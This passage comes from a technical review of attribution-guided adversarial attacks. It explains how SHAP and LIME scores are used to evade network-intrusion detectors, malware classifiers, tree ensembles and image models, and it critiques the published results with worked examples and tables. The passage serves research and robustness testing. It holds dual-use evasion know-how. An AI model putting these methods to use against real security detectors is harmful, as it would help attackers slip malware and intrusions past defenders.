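XSub can get worse with a larger $k$ because it replaces every selected feature, whether or not the change helps. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 3$, its success rate reached 96.01% at 90 pixels but tended to fall at 120. Vu and colleagues attribute the decline to low-ranked pixels, which are replaced almost at random.

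The attacks on detectors use short lists of features, perhaps because a small $k$ leaves fewer relations to break. Okada et al. and Mangiacapre et al. both shortlist three features and change one, and PX-UAP worked best using scores for only the top three features. ETA's success rate varied by only about two percentage points as its initial list grew from 4 to 12 features.

However, changing one feature at a time fails when two features must change together, as in the saturated model. This might be why the attack by Mangiacapre and colleagues failed on six flows, but they left combinations of features to future work.

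A tester should report success for several values of $k$, or choose $k$ on one set of flows and measure success on another. Comparing only a guided attack's result at its best $k$ with a rival's result at a fixed setting would favour the guided attack even if its scores were uninformative.

### One ranking for each input or one for the whole dataset

JSMA, FastJSMA and XSub rank the features separately for each input. The three attribution attacks on intrusion detectors instead combine scores from many flows into one shared ranking. This averages out some of the random variation in SHAP scores, and the computation needed for the ranking does not grow with the number of flows attacked. A shared ranking can also work on flows whose scores were never computed, as the 94% result shows.

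A shared ranking can hide features that matter only to some flows. Suppose feature $A$ has a score of 0.9 on 40 flows and 0 on 60 others, while feature $B$ has a score of 0.2 on all 100. Ranking by mean score puts $A$ first, with a mean of 0.36 against 0.2 for $B$, but ranking by median puts $B$ first because $A$'s median is 0. A separate ranking for each flow would put $A$ first on the 40 flows where it scores 0.9 and $B$ first on the other 60.

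Averaging signed scores causes a similar problem. A feature that scores 0.5 on half the flows and −0.5 on the other half has a mean score of zero, even though it influences every prediction. Averaging absolute values keeps the feature in the ranking but discards the direction of its influence.

Ranking features separately for each type of attack is a reasonable compromise. It made little difference for Mangiacapre and colleagues, since TTL came first for all five attack types in their dataset. It mattered more for Okada and colleagues, whose CIC-IDS2017 model had no overlap between the top three features for password guessing and the top three for cross-site scripting.

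JSMA recomputes its ranking after every change, whereas the attribution attacks on detectors compute theirs once. Computing it once is harmless if only one feature changes, but with ten changes, the scores may be out of date before the attack ends, as the results of El-Mahmoud and colleagues suggest.

### Removing fixed features before taking the top $k$

If an attacker selects the top $k$ features before removing those that cannot change, fixed features take up places on the list. This happened in both of Okada and colleagues' TON_IoT tests.

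| Rank | Password guessing | Cross-site scripting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Connection state (rejected) | Protocol (rejected) |
| 2 | Service (rejected) | Connection state (rejected) |
| 3 | Bytes from source | Bytes from source |
| 4 | Packets from source | Packets from source |
| 5 | Protocol (rejected) | Duration |

Only one of the top three features was usable in each case, so the researchers moved down the list to replace the other two. For cross-site scripting, they chose duration, which ranked fifth, because it was less correlated with the other features. An automatic attack that took the top three features and then removed the fixed ones would have missed duration.

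For a rough estimate, suppose an attacker controls 42 of 82 features, as in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, and a feature's rank is unrelated to whether it is controllable. The top three would then contain 1.5 controllable features on average, and about 11% of top-three lists would contain none.

The order also affects comparisons with random selection, which should draw only from features that the attacker can change. In the study by Mangiacapre and colleagues, ten of the 60 inputs were packet directions, which never changed the label. Leaving them out would raise the expected success of three random tries from 54% to about 62%, under the same assumptions.

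The attacker should treat derived features differently from fixed ones, passing the influence of derived features on to the modifiable features before removing anything from the list. ETA ranks all the features before applying its mask and formulas, so its initial list can include features that the attack cannot set directly, as it does with mean packet length, one of the six botnet features.

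## Using the sign of a score to keep or undo changes

A guidance rule can use only the sign of attribution scores and ignore their size. A positive score means a feature's value supports the correct label relative to the baseline input, and a negative score means it counts against that label. The rule changes features with positive scores and leaves those with negative scores alone, since they already help the attacker. It comes from two 2021 studies by Amich and Eshete. One uses the signs to choose features before an attack, and the other, EG-Booster, uses them to repair an attack's output.

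### Comparing an attack's changes with explanations

In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) point out that an attack's success rate does not show which changes mattered. They attack a model, explain its new prediction and look up the score of every feature the attack changed. They count a change as helpful if the feature now opposes the correct label, and as an error if it still supports the label.

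For a model with two labels, the precision of an altered input is the share of changed features that now oppose the correct label. If an attack changes ten features, and six then oppose the correct label, three support it and one is neutral, the precision is 0.6 and the error is 0.3. With more labels, the precision also depends on how many changed features support each wrong label. For each model, the study reports the share of adversarial examples with a precision above 0.5 and the average error.

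The experiments use three datasets. CuckooTrace describes 40,000 Windows programs by 1,549 yes-or-no features of their behaviour. EMBER describes programs by 2,351 features extracted without running them. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits. On CuckooTrace, the attack switched features from 0 to 1 until the label changed, and on MNIST it added random noise to the background. None of the attacks used gradients, and the researchers chose them partly for convenience.

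On average across eight models, only 55% of the adversarial examples had a precision above 0.5, and 36% of the changes were errors. The researchers then explained each input before the attack, using LIME for the programs and SHAP for the digits, and let the attack change only features with positive scores.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy after attack | Accuracy after guided attack | Average error | Average error, guided |
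|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuckooTrace, neural network | 6.05% | 0% | 32.96% | 14.22% |
| CuckooTrace, logistic regression | 21.75% | 0% | 38.92% | 6% |
| CuckooTrace, random forest | 18.61% | 0% | 60.73% | 51.31% |
| CuckooTrace, decision tree | 7.8% | 1.41% | 37.86% | 3.41% |
| CuckooTrace, extra trees | 16.27% | 0% | 54.62% | 1.21% |
| EMBER, LightGBM | 56.06% | 27.16% | 7.47% | 2.69% |
| EMBER, neural network | 12.08% | 11.7% | 4.89% | 2.71% |
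| MNIST, neural network | 33.1% | 24.67% | 49.40% | 43.4% |

Guidance lowered the accuracy of all eight models, by an average of 13.4 percentage points. But the table doesn't fit well with the idea that wasted changes had made the attacks less effective. LightGBM, a tree ensemble, had one of the lowest error rates before guidance, yet its accuracy fell the most, by 28.9 points. The guided attack fooled the random forest every time, although LIME still counted more than half of the attack's changes as errors.

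The drop in average error is weaker evidence than the drop in accuracy, because the study used the same explanation method to select the features and to evaluate that selection. The study also has no comparison with a random selection of the same number of features, or with a gradient attack.

### How EG-Booster repairs an attack

Amich and Eshete say the guided attacks in the diagnosis study inspired EG-Booster. They call it the first method to use explanations for testing a model's robustness to adversarial examples, although Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues (2020) had already used explanations to pick the features to change in *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability*. That earlier work ranked features by importance. EG-Booster adds a rule for keeping or undoing changes based on the sign of each score.

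EG-Booster takes the output of another attack, the starting attack, and works through three steps:

1. It computes SHAP values for the original input and the correct label.
2. It restores features with negative scores to their original values, one at a time. If the starting attack had fooled the model and a restoration brings back the correct label, EG-Booster reinstates that change.
3. If the model still gives the correct label, EG-Booster goes through the features with positive scores. It adds a random permitted change to each, shrinking the change if the perturbation exceeds the budget, and stops once the label flips.

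When the starting attack has failed, step 2 restores every negative feature without a check, to free part of the budget for step 3. This works under an $L_2$ budget but not under an $L_\infty$ budget, which limits each feature separately. Step 3 keeps any change that fits the budget, even if it makes the model more confident in the correct label.

### A five-feature example

Suppose a detector computes $f = 4a - 2b + 3c - d + 2e - 3$ and labels a record malicious if $f > 0$. The baseline input has 0.5 for every feature, which gives $f = 0$. The malicious record below has $f = 1.0$, and an $L_\infty$ budget lets each feature move by up to 0.15.

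| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Weight | 4 | −2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Attribution score | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Direction that lowers $f$ | down | up | down | up | down |
| Drop in $f$ from a move of 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

For example, a starting attack that lowers $a$ and $c$ and raises $d$, each by 0.15, brings $f$ to −0.2 and so succeeds. EG-Booster then tries restoring $c$ and $d$, the two changed features with negative scores. Restoring $c$ raises $f$ to 0.25 and brings back the malicious label, so EG-Booster reapplies that change. Restoring $d$ raises $f$ only to −0.05, so the attack still succeeds and EG-Booster leaves $d$ at its original value. The attack now changes two features instead of three. A tester who ignored the scores and tried to undo all three changes, in any order, would reach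 the same record with one more model evaluation.

A weaker starting attack might change only $c$ and $d$ and lower $f$ to 0.4. This attack fails, so EG-Booster restores both features and $f$ returns to 1.0. It then makes random changes to $a$, $b$ and $e$. Even with full moves of 0.15, only one of the eight combinations of directions ($a$ down, $b$ up and $e$ down) flips the label. If EG-Booster had kept the changes to $c$ and $d$, lowering $a$ would have been enough to flip it.

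### Results by starting attack

Amich and Eshete tested EG-Booster on an MNIST network and two CIFAR-10 networks, one of which was adversarially trained, with PGD examples in its training data. They started from FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and four other attacks. BIM repeats FGSM in small steps from the original input, and MIM adds momentum to those steps. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted label, and SPSA estimates gradients from outputs at random nearby points. The table gives success rates before and after the repair, with a stated budget of 0.3.

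| Starting attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, $L_2$ | not tested | 22.36% → 30.14% | 9.75% → 18.05% |
| FGSM, $L_\infty$ | 28.20% → 89.71% | 83.04% → 87.45% | 73.27% → 74.73% |
| BIM, $L_\infty$ | 49.92% → 89.08% | not tested | not tested |
| PGD, $L_2$ | 99.80% → 99.89% | 22.46% → 31.12% | 9.66% → 18.37% |
| PGD, $L_\infty$ | 55.09% → 88.69% | 91.07% → 92.34% | 86.25% → 86.76% |
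| Carlini–Wagner, $L_2$ | 99.14% → 99.72% | 99.22% → 99.22% | 99.00% → 99.75% |
| MIM, $L_\infty$ | 41.34% → 79.08% | not tested | not tested |
| HopSkipJump, $L_\infty$ | not tested | 14.04% → 28.87% | not tested |
| SPSA, $L_\infty$ | not tested | not tested | 10.80% → 23.46% |

The average gain was 28.78 percentage points on MNIST, about 6 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 5.41 on the adversarially trained one. The last network was trained against $L_2$ perturbations of up to 0.5. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 on its 3,072 inputs allows an $L_2$ norm of up to 16.6, which explains why the $L_\infty$ attacks succeeded so often even without guidance.

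EG-Booster also tended to leave fewer pixels changed. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it cut the number of changes made by the Carlini–Wagner attack by 52.16% without losing any successes. Changing fewer pixels helps under an $L_0$ budget but usually doesn't change the $L_\infty$ norm. Roughly half of all scores may well be negative, and if so, a cut of about half would mean that nearly every restoration was accepted. A random half of the pixels might have been just as easy to restore.

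The researchers describe HopSkipJump, SPSA and MIM as black-box attacks and argue that EG-Booster suits black-box testing because SHAP has no access to the model. But the version of SHAP they use, Deep Explainer, needs the network's internals. MIM follows a gradient, so it also needs white-box access, either to the target or to a substitute. The results labelled black-box therefore don't show what an attacker who sees only the model's outputs could achieve.

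### Weak starting attacks

Amich and Eshete observe that the attacks that started out weakest gained the most. This is partly because an attack that already succeeds 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. A fairer measure is the share of failures that the repair turned into successes. For FGSM with an $L_\infty$ budget, that share was 86% on MNIST, 26% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 5% on the adversarially trained one.

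The MNIST figures look impressive mainly because the gradient attacks did so badly. Any perturbation with an $L_2$ norm of at most 0.3 also has an $L_\infty$ norm of at most 0.3, because no single pixel can change by more than the length of the whole vector. If both PGD runs used the stated budget, the $L_\infty$ run could therefore have found the same perturbations as the $L_2$ run. Yet it succeeded on only 55.09% of the images, compared with 99.80% for the $L_2$ run. Either the $L_\infty$ run searched badly or the $L_2$ run had a larger budget than the paper states. PGD's listed step parameter of 0.5 exceeds the entire $L_\infty$ budget, which could be one cause of a poor search.

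FGSM's 28.20% is also low. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that FGSM alone fooled a different MNIST network on 89.4% of images with a smaller budget of 0.25. EG-Booster raised FGSM to about that level.

Before the repair, HopSkipJump fooled the ordinary network on 14.04% of the CIFAR-10 images, while a single FGSM step within the same budget fooled it on 83.04%. The network misclassifies 13.59% of unaltered test images, so if those count as successes, HopSkipJump added almost no errors. The success rates of the $L_2$ versions of FGSM and PGD against the adversarially trained network were similarly close to its 7.64% error rate on unaltered images.

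On both CIFAR-10 networks, using a better starting attack helped more than adding guidance to a weaker one. With an $L_\infty$ budget, PGD alone reached 91.07% and 86.25%, while FGSM with EG-Booster reached 87.45% and 74.73%.

### Scores or extra search

EG-Booster cannot lower a success rate. If the starting attack worked, every restoration has to preserve the success and step 3 never runs, and if it failed, the result can't get worse. This would be true even if the signs were assigned at random, so an improvement doesn't by itself show that the scores were useful. A large enough improvement might, if a repair without scores could not match it. The diagnosis study had no safeguard against turning a success into a failure, so its improvement on all eight models is better evidence in this respect, although its attacks were weak.

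Amich and Eshete's evaluation lacks an experiment with a repair that visits features in random order, makes the same kind of random changes and uses the same number of model evaluations. Their repair can take one evaluation per feature, or up to 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, in addition to the computation of the SHAP values. The PGD runs stopped after at most 100 iterations. EG-Booster took an average of 0.55 seconds per image on MNIST, 27 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 82 on the adversarially trained one. At 27 seconds each, 10,000 images take about 75 hours, which a gradient attack could use for many restarts.

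Other researchers had already developed both parts of the repair without using explanations. Carlini and Wagner's $L_0$ attack starts with every pixel free to change. It runs their $L_2$ attack, uses the gradient at the altered image to find the pixels that matter least, and fixes those at their original values. It repeats these steps until the $L_2$ attack fails. The attack recomputes the gradient for each altered image, whereas EG-Booster relies on scores for the unaltered input.

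*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes SimBA, a counterpart to step 3. SimBA picks a random direction and adds or subtracts a small step, depending on which lowers the probability of the correct label. In the five-feature example, testing both directions for each feature, in any order, flips the label after at most four features, or eight evaluations. But SimBA needs output probabilities, while EG-Booster's own checks need only the label.

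Amich and Eshete released their code with instructions for CIFAR-10, so other researchers could add the random-order comparison. No independent replication seems to have appeared, and the two researchers do not seem to have answered the objection about extra search. A university profile of Amich, *How We Make Artificial Intelligence Safer* (Dau, 2024), describes EG-Booster as a way to remove inconsequential perturbations. The results support this description better than the stronger claim that EG-Booster raises the success rate. According to the profile, Amich later studied inputs unlike a model's training data.

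### What the stability test measured

SHAP values can vary from run to run, so Amich and Eshete tested whether EG-Booster's results also vary. They repeated the attacks up to ten times on 1,000 images and compared the labels the model gave the altered images. The labels agreed almost 100% of the time, while SHAP's ten highest-ranked features agreed less often. They attribute this to EG-Booster using only the signs of the scores, which change less than the rankings.

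The explanation is reasonable, but a repair with useless scores would also do well on the test. A starting attack that succeeds will still succeed in every run, whatever the signs are, and a fixed list of arbitrary signs would also be perfectly stable. The test therefore shows that a tester can expect similar labels on a second run, but not whether the signs identify the right features. Amich and Eshete acknowledge that EG-Booster depends on the explanation method getting those signs right.

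### Why a positive score does not give a direction

The sign of a feature's score alone doesn't determine which way to change the feature to lower $f$. In the five-feature example, $a$ and $b$ both have positive scores, but lowering $f$ requires lowering $a$ and raising $b$, because $a$ has a positive weight and is above its baseline, while $b$ has a negative weight and is below its baseline.

For a linear model, moving a feature with a positive score towards its baseline always lowers $f$, so $a$ should fall from 0.7 towards 0.5 and $b$ should rise from 0.2 towards 0.5. EG-Booster instead draws a random change. For nonlinear models, moving towards the baseline can fail to lower $f$, since two models can give a feature the same score and respond in opposite ways to a small change.

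Yes-or-no features largely avoid the problem because only one change is possible. Amich and Eshete suggest this is why guidance worked so well on CuckooTrace. The baseline still matters. If it is 0, a feature that is already 0 has a Shapley value of zero, which doesn't show what would happen if the feature were changed to 1.

*Boundary on the Table* (2025) makes this mistake explicitly in a rule it proposes for random forests. The rule takes the feature with the largest absolute SHAP value and moves it in the direction of that value's sign. The paper argues in its proof that this feature is the most influential one, but this at best establishes which feature to change, not which way to move it. The rule would move $a$ and $b$ the same way, whichever label the scores explain, so it would be wrong about one of them.

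The SHAP attack by Mollard and colleagues uses a pixel's value to choose the direction of the change. They found pixels in the middle of the brightness range tend to have scores near zero, so their formula darkens bright pixels and brightens dark ones, in proportion to the size of the score. This resembles moving a feature towards its baseline. The attack beat an iterative version of FGSM on three of four image datasets and lost on the fourth, 89% to 98%. The researchers matched the two attacks by how visible the changes looked, not by a norm, so the comparison does not show which attack works better within a fixed budget.

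### Should negative features stay unchanged?

A negative score means that a feature already counts against the correct label, but the attacker may be able to push it further. In the example, $c$ has a negative score, yet lowering it by 0.15 reduces $f$ by 0.45, a larger drop than from any other feature except $a$. If the budget were 0.1 per feature, changing only the features with positive scores could lower $f$ by at most 0.8, which is not enough to flip the label, while changing all five could lower it by 1.2.

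Mollard and colleagues also argue against leaving negative features alone. Neighbouring pixels carry overlapping information, so a network may still recognise a pattern after an attack has neutralised the pixels that support it. They recommend strengthening the pixels that oppose the correct label by moving them towards black or white. But their published formula uses the absolute value of the score, so it moves negative pixels towards the middle of the brightness range as well.

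*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (2022) applies the same idea to neurons inside a network. Its attack lowers the total attribution of one layer, which shrinks positive attributions and makes negative ones more negative. The researchers included a parameter that sets the balance between these two effects to find out which matters more for transfer to other models. EG-Booster rules out changes to negative features, which in effect assumes that the positive ones matter more.

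### Undoing changes to a flow record

EG-Booster's published tests use only images, which stay valid when one pixel is restored, but restoring a single feature of a flow record can make the record invalid. Suppose an attack stretches a flow of 10 packets from 1 second to 2 and recomputes the rate as 5 packets per second. If the duration has a negative score and EG-Booster restores it to 1 second, the record still lists a rate of 5 when the true rate is 10. Restoring the rate later would fix this, but that happens only if the rate also has a negative score and the model still gives the wrong label.

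It is safer to restore only modifiable features and recompute every derived feature before evaluating the model. The explanation that produces the scores should also recompute derived features, because in the earlier example the sign for the packet count reversed once the rate depended on it. Features joined by an inequality may need to be restored together. Each accepted restoration must satisfy the domain constraints as well as fool the model, because a repair that checks only the label can lower the valid success rate even if it never lowers the ordinary success rate.

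## Attribution scores where gradients are missing or misleading

A decision tree compares features with fixed thresholds, so its output jumps at each threshold and stays flat in between. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives FGSM and PGD no direction to move in. Ensembles of trees, such as random forests and XGBoost, have the same problem. For an attacker who sees only labels, the output of any model is flat except where the label changes. SHAP and LIME can still produce scores in these cases because they need only outputs, so guidance is most likely to help here.

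Suppose a detector gives a record 2 points if $a > 0.5$ and 1 point if $b > 0.3$, and flags any record with more than 2 points. The attacker may move each feature by up to 0.2, and the baseline is zero for both.

| | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Values of $a$ and $b$ | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.4 |
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Feature that can cross its threshold | $a$ | $b$ |

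The scores show that both features matter, which the gradient does not and cannot show. But they are identical for the two records because they measure the height of each jump, not the distance to it. A tester who changed only the top-ranked feature would succeed on the first record and fail on the second. Without using the scores, a tester could flip either record half the time by moving both features by 0.2 in random directions.

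### A gradient estimate that makes XGBoost look robust

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey show how badly a poorly chosen attack can mislead a tester. They summarise each attack with a Robustness Index:

$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

This index is the model's average accuracy under attack over all budgets from 0 to $\varepsilon_{\max}$. A model that stayed perfect up to half the largest budget and then got everything wrong would have an index of 0.5. If the index is close to the accuracy without an attack, the attack hardly ever worked. The study scales every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and uses $L_\infty$ budgets up to 0.3.

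ZOO estimates the slope of the loss by changing one feature slightly and dividing the change in the loss by the change in the feature. Square Attack makes random changes within the perturbation budget and keeps those that raise the loss, without estimating a slope. HopSkipJump uses only the model's predicted labels to find the decision boundary and move along it. The table gives the index for one set of phishing pages and three sets of network traffic.

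| Dataset and model | Accuracy, no attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Phishing, random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| UNSW-NB15, random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| NF-ToN-IoT, XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| NF-ToN-IoT, random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
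| HIKARI-2021, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |
| HIKARI-2021, random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |

On the phishing data, XGBoost looks almost invulnerable to ZOO, with an index of 0.980, but its index falls to 0.362 under Square Attack. A tester who relied on ZOO would also choose the wrong model, since XGBoost scores higher than the random forest under ZOO but far lower under Square Attack. The gap between the two attacks on XGBoost was consistent, averaging between 0.53 and 0.58 over five random seeds on every dataset.

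ZOO had ample queries, using 980 per phishing record at each budget, compared with 150 for Square Attack. Raising its steps from 20 to 200 did not change the index for XGBoost on that dataset. Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that ZOO fails because the surface is flat. However, their tests varied the number of probes and steps, not the width of each probe. In the two-feature example, a probe of 0.2 finds a threshold within reach that a probe of 0.01 misses.

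Their explanation for the random forest is that averaging makes its output smoother, but a forest is also flat between thresholds. On two of the datasets, its trees could be twice as deep as XGBoost's, which allows many more thresholds. With more thresholds, a narrow probe is more likely to cross one.

The study confirms that estimated gradients, which ZOO relies on, can fail on trees. But the attack that succeeded, Square Attack, was a random search that used no explanations. A guided attack on trees should therefore have to beat Square Attack, since beating ZOO proves little.

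Label-only attacks have more room for improvement. HopSkipJump's index for XGBoost was only 0.06 higher than Square Attack's on NF-ToN-IoT, which has ten features, but 0.29 to 0.51 higher on the three datasets with more than 40. A good shortlist would reduce the number of features a label-only attack has to search. The study did not test this, and it gave HopSkipJump only eight rounds of 20 samples, so a larger query budget might also close the gap.

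Some of the successful changes also gave features values they cannot have. The paper describes the phishing features as having two or three values. Switching a two-valued feature moves it by at least two standard deviations, far beyond the largest budget of 0.3, so an attack that kept such features valid could not change them.

### When the tester can read the trees

A tester who owns the model can look up its thresholds. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) turn the attack into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each comparison with a threshold becomes a yes-or-no variable, and further constraints keep the answers consistent and require them to produce the wrong label. A solver then finds the nearest record that evades the model.

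The method accepts additional linear constraints, so it can handle many domain constraints directly, but not the one that ties a packet rate to packets and time, which is nonlinear. Kantchelian and colleagues also describe a faster, approximate attack that, like ZOO, relies on finite differences, which it computes quickly by using the structure of the trees. Both boosted trees and random forests were extremely vulnerable in their tests on handwritten digits. An attacker with white-box access can therefore succeed without gradients.

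Exact search can be slow, but a shortlist of features can speed it up. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) noticed that successful attacks on one ensemble keep changing the same few features. Their method attacks a few hundred records, counts how often each feature changes and keeps those that change most often. For later records, it fixes all the other features and deletes every branch that the record can no longer reach, which leaves a much smaller problem for the solver.

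On ten datasets with 33 to 784 features, the shortlist contained 19.1% of the features on average. Searching only the shortlisted features made two existing attacks 7.7 times faster on average and up to about 35 times faster. On average, this restricted search missed 6.4% of the adversarial examples that a full search would have found. A slower variant runs the full search whenever the restricted one fails, so it misses none that the full search can find.

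This is good evidence for concentrating on a few features, but the shortlist comes from counting which features past successful attacks exploited, not from attribution scores. The counts also reflect how close a feature's thresholds tend to be, which Shapley values do not. Cascioli and colleagues did not compare this shortlist with one based on attribution scores.

### A SHAP-guided search with only labels

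Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues designed the attack in *Boundary on the Table* for an attacker who sees only labels and faces a mixture of numbers and categories. It has four stages:

1. The attack picks a feature at random, with a probability proportional to the absolute size of its SHAP value. It adds random noise to a number and then restores its range and type, or swaps a category for another valid one.
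2. It increases the size of the changes until the label changes.
3. It repeatedly tests a point between the last record with the original label and the first with a new label, which narrows down the position of the boundary.
4. It moves features back towards their original values and keeps each move only if the label stays wrong.

The aim is to minimise a weighted distance, where $\phi_j$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$:

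$$d(x, x')^2 = \sum_j |\phi_j|\,(x_j - x'_j)^2$$

The sampler favours features with high scores, but the distance penalises changes to them more heavily. If two features have scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the sampler picks the first four times as often, while the distance gives four times as much weight to the same squared change in it. Kazoom and colleagues argue that the heavier penalty encourages small, targeted changes. The distance also favours changes to features that the model ignores, and a feature with a score of zero could change by any amount without increasing $d$. A small value of $d$ therefore does not guarantee a small perturbation under any ordinary norm.

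The rule for categories has a similar flaw. It favors swaps between categories whose SHAP values are similar in absolute size. A swap from a category with a SHAP value of 0.5 to one with −0.5 therefore counts as no change, even though it reverses the feature's influence and may be what an attacker wants.

The paper does not explain how an attacker who sees only labels obtains SHAP values. There are at least three possibilities, each with a different cost:

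- The attacker could code the labels as 0 and 1 and run Kernel SHAP on them. This keeps to label-only access but takes many extra queries.
- The attacker could train a substitute model and explain that instead. The scores would then describe the substitute, which may rely on different features.
- The attacker could use TreeSHAP, which computes the values from the structure of the trees. This requires white-box access, and anyone with that access could read the thresholds too.

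The choice matters because the paper presents the attack as needing few queries. It reports an average of 3 to 10 iterations, but this doesn't measure queries, since finding the boundary and refining the result both require the model's labels. The paper also doesn't count the computation needed for the SHAP values. On the two larger datasets, which cover forest types and credit card approvals, the average for seven of the eight models was exactly 10 iterations, the maximum allowed, so almost every attack on those models must have run to the limit.

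The attacks succeeded against all eight models, from logistic regression to the tabular foundation model TabPFN, 100% of the time on three small datasets and at least 95% of the time on the two larger ones. But the paper reports no norm budget or perturbation size with these rates, and a large enough change can fool any model.

On some datasets, the model may even have been right to change its answer. Balance-Scale records the weight and distance on each side of a scale, and the label is the side that tips. A scale with a weight of 2 at distance 2 on the left and a weight of 1 at distance 3 on the right tips left, because 4 exceeds 3. Doubling the right-hand weight makes it tip right. Similarly, changing a square in tic-tac-toe can change the winner. RoBERTa without fine-tuning was only 22% accurate on tic-tac-toe before any attack, so its 100% failure rate afterwards is little evidence that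 the attack worked.

The comparison with other attacks uses success rates from earlier papers. On credit card approvals, an earlier black-box attack fooled a logistic regression model 59.54% of the time, against 97.43% for the SHAP-guided search. The rates for a decision tree were 32.37% and 95.73%. However, the attacks were tested on different models. The earlier logistic regression had an accuracy of 84.39% before the attack, and the newer one 74.81%. LowProFool, a white-box attack, had already reached a 96.8% success rate on a neural network.

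Kazoom and colleagues did not run HopSkipJump on their own models, although it needs the same access as their attack. They also did not run their attack with every feature equally likely to be picked. This second test would be easy, and it would show how much the SHAP scores add to the boundary search, which could succeed without them.

### Weak gradients in image networks

Neural networks have gradients, but these can mislead an attack. With gradient masking, a model's gradients are tiny, noisy or misdirected even though adversarial examples exist near the input. A gradient attack then fails and the model looks robust. The capped model, with its flat region around the input, was an extreme case.

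Mollard and colleagues argue that SHAP values avoid this problem because they depend on the model's output and not on the slope of its loss. Their attack changes a pixel with brightness $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, as follows:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \begin{cases} -|\phi| & \text{if } x \ge 1 - h \text{ and } |\phi| \ge v \\ +|\phi| & \text{if } x \le h \text{ and } |\phi| \ge v \end{cases}$$

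Here $\phi$ is the pixel's SHAP value, and $\varepsilon$ is a multiplier, not a budget. The threshold $v$ excludes pixels with weak scores, and $h$, usually 0.2 to 0.3, excludes those of medium brightness. The researchers suggest starting with $v = 2\sigma$ and $\varepsilon = 1/(20\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. With these settings, a pixel with a score at the threshold changes by 0.1, and one with a score of $6\sigma$ changes by 0.3.

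The table gives the full results of their comparison with iterative FGSM.

| Dataset | FGSM | SHAP attack | Largest change per pixel, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 52% | 73% | 0.2 |
| Cats and dogs | 98% | 89% | 0.01 |
| MNIST digits | 34% | 60% | 0.2 |
| Human faces | 69% | 98% | 0.2 |

Because the researchers matched the two attacks by eye, the budgets are unequal, and how they differ depends on the norm. The SHAP attack has no limit per pixel, so it may exceed FGSM's 0.2. It also leaves most pixels unchanged, so its $L_2$ norm may be much smaller. On a face image with 12,288 values, changing every value by 0.2 gives an $L_2$ norm of 22.2, whereas changing 5% of them by 0.15 gives 3.7. The SHAP attack might well look better under an $L_2$ budget and worse under an $L_\infty$ budget, but the paper reports neither comparison.

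The cats and dogs result is hard to reconcile with the claim about magnitudes. FGSM fooled the largest network in the study 98% of the time while moving each pixel by no more than 0.01. The SHAP attack did worse, even though under the recommended settings it moves every pixel it touches by at least ten times as much.

Mollard and colleagues blame gradient masking for FGSM's uneven results. Their main evidence is that FGSM sometimes made the network more confident in the correct label. That could also result from a poor search, since a gradient attack that keeps the best input it has found would never return one worse than the original. The paper doesn't report how many steps FGSM took or how large they were. FGSM's 34% on MNIST is low compared with the 89.4% that Goodfellow and colleagues got from a single, slightly larger step.

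Rajhans and Khawarey give an example of how step size alone can produce such a result. Against their neural network, PGD with ten steps of 0.01 did worse than single-step FGSM. They attribute this to the projection that keeps PGD within the budget. A simpler explanation is that ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget. The results on UNSW-NB15, where a lower index means a stronger attack, fit this explanation.

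| Attack | Furthest a feature can move | Robustness Index |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, steps of 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, steps of 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.761 |
| PGD, steps of 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.724 |
| FGSM, one step | 0.3 | 0.713 |
| PGD, steps of 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.679 |
| PGD, steps of 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.674 |

PGD overtook FGSM once its steps were long enough to use the whole perturbation budget. The gradients were the same throughout, so gradient masking cannot explain why PGD did worse with shorter steps.

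A tester can check whether an attack is searching poorly by raising its budget. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attack can turn every image into the same grey square, so the model can classify at most one class correctly. On ten equally common digits, an attack that works properly must succeed at least 90% of the time. If a gradient attack succeeds less often, the problem is in its gradients or its settings. The SHAP attack needs to be compared with a version of PGD that passes this check, uses several random starts and follows gradients of the raw class scores as well as the loss.

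### What an explanation costs in model queries

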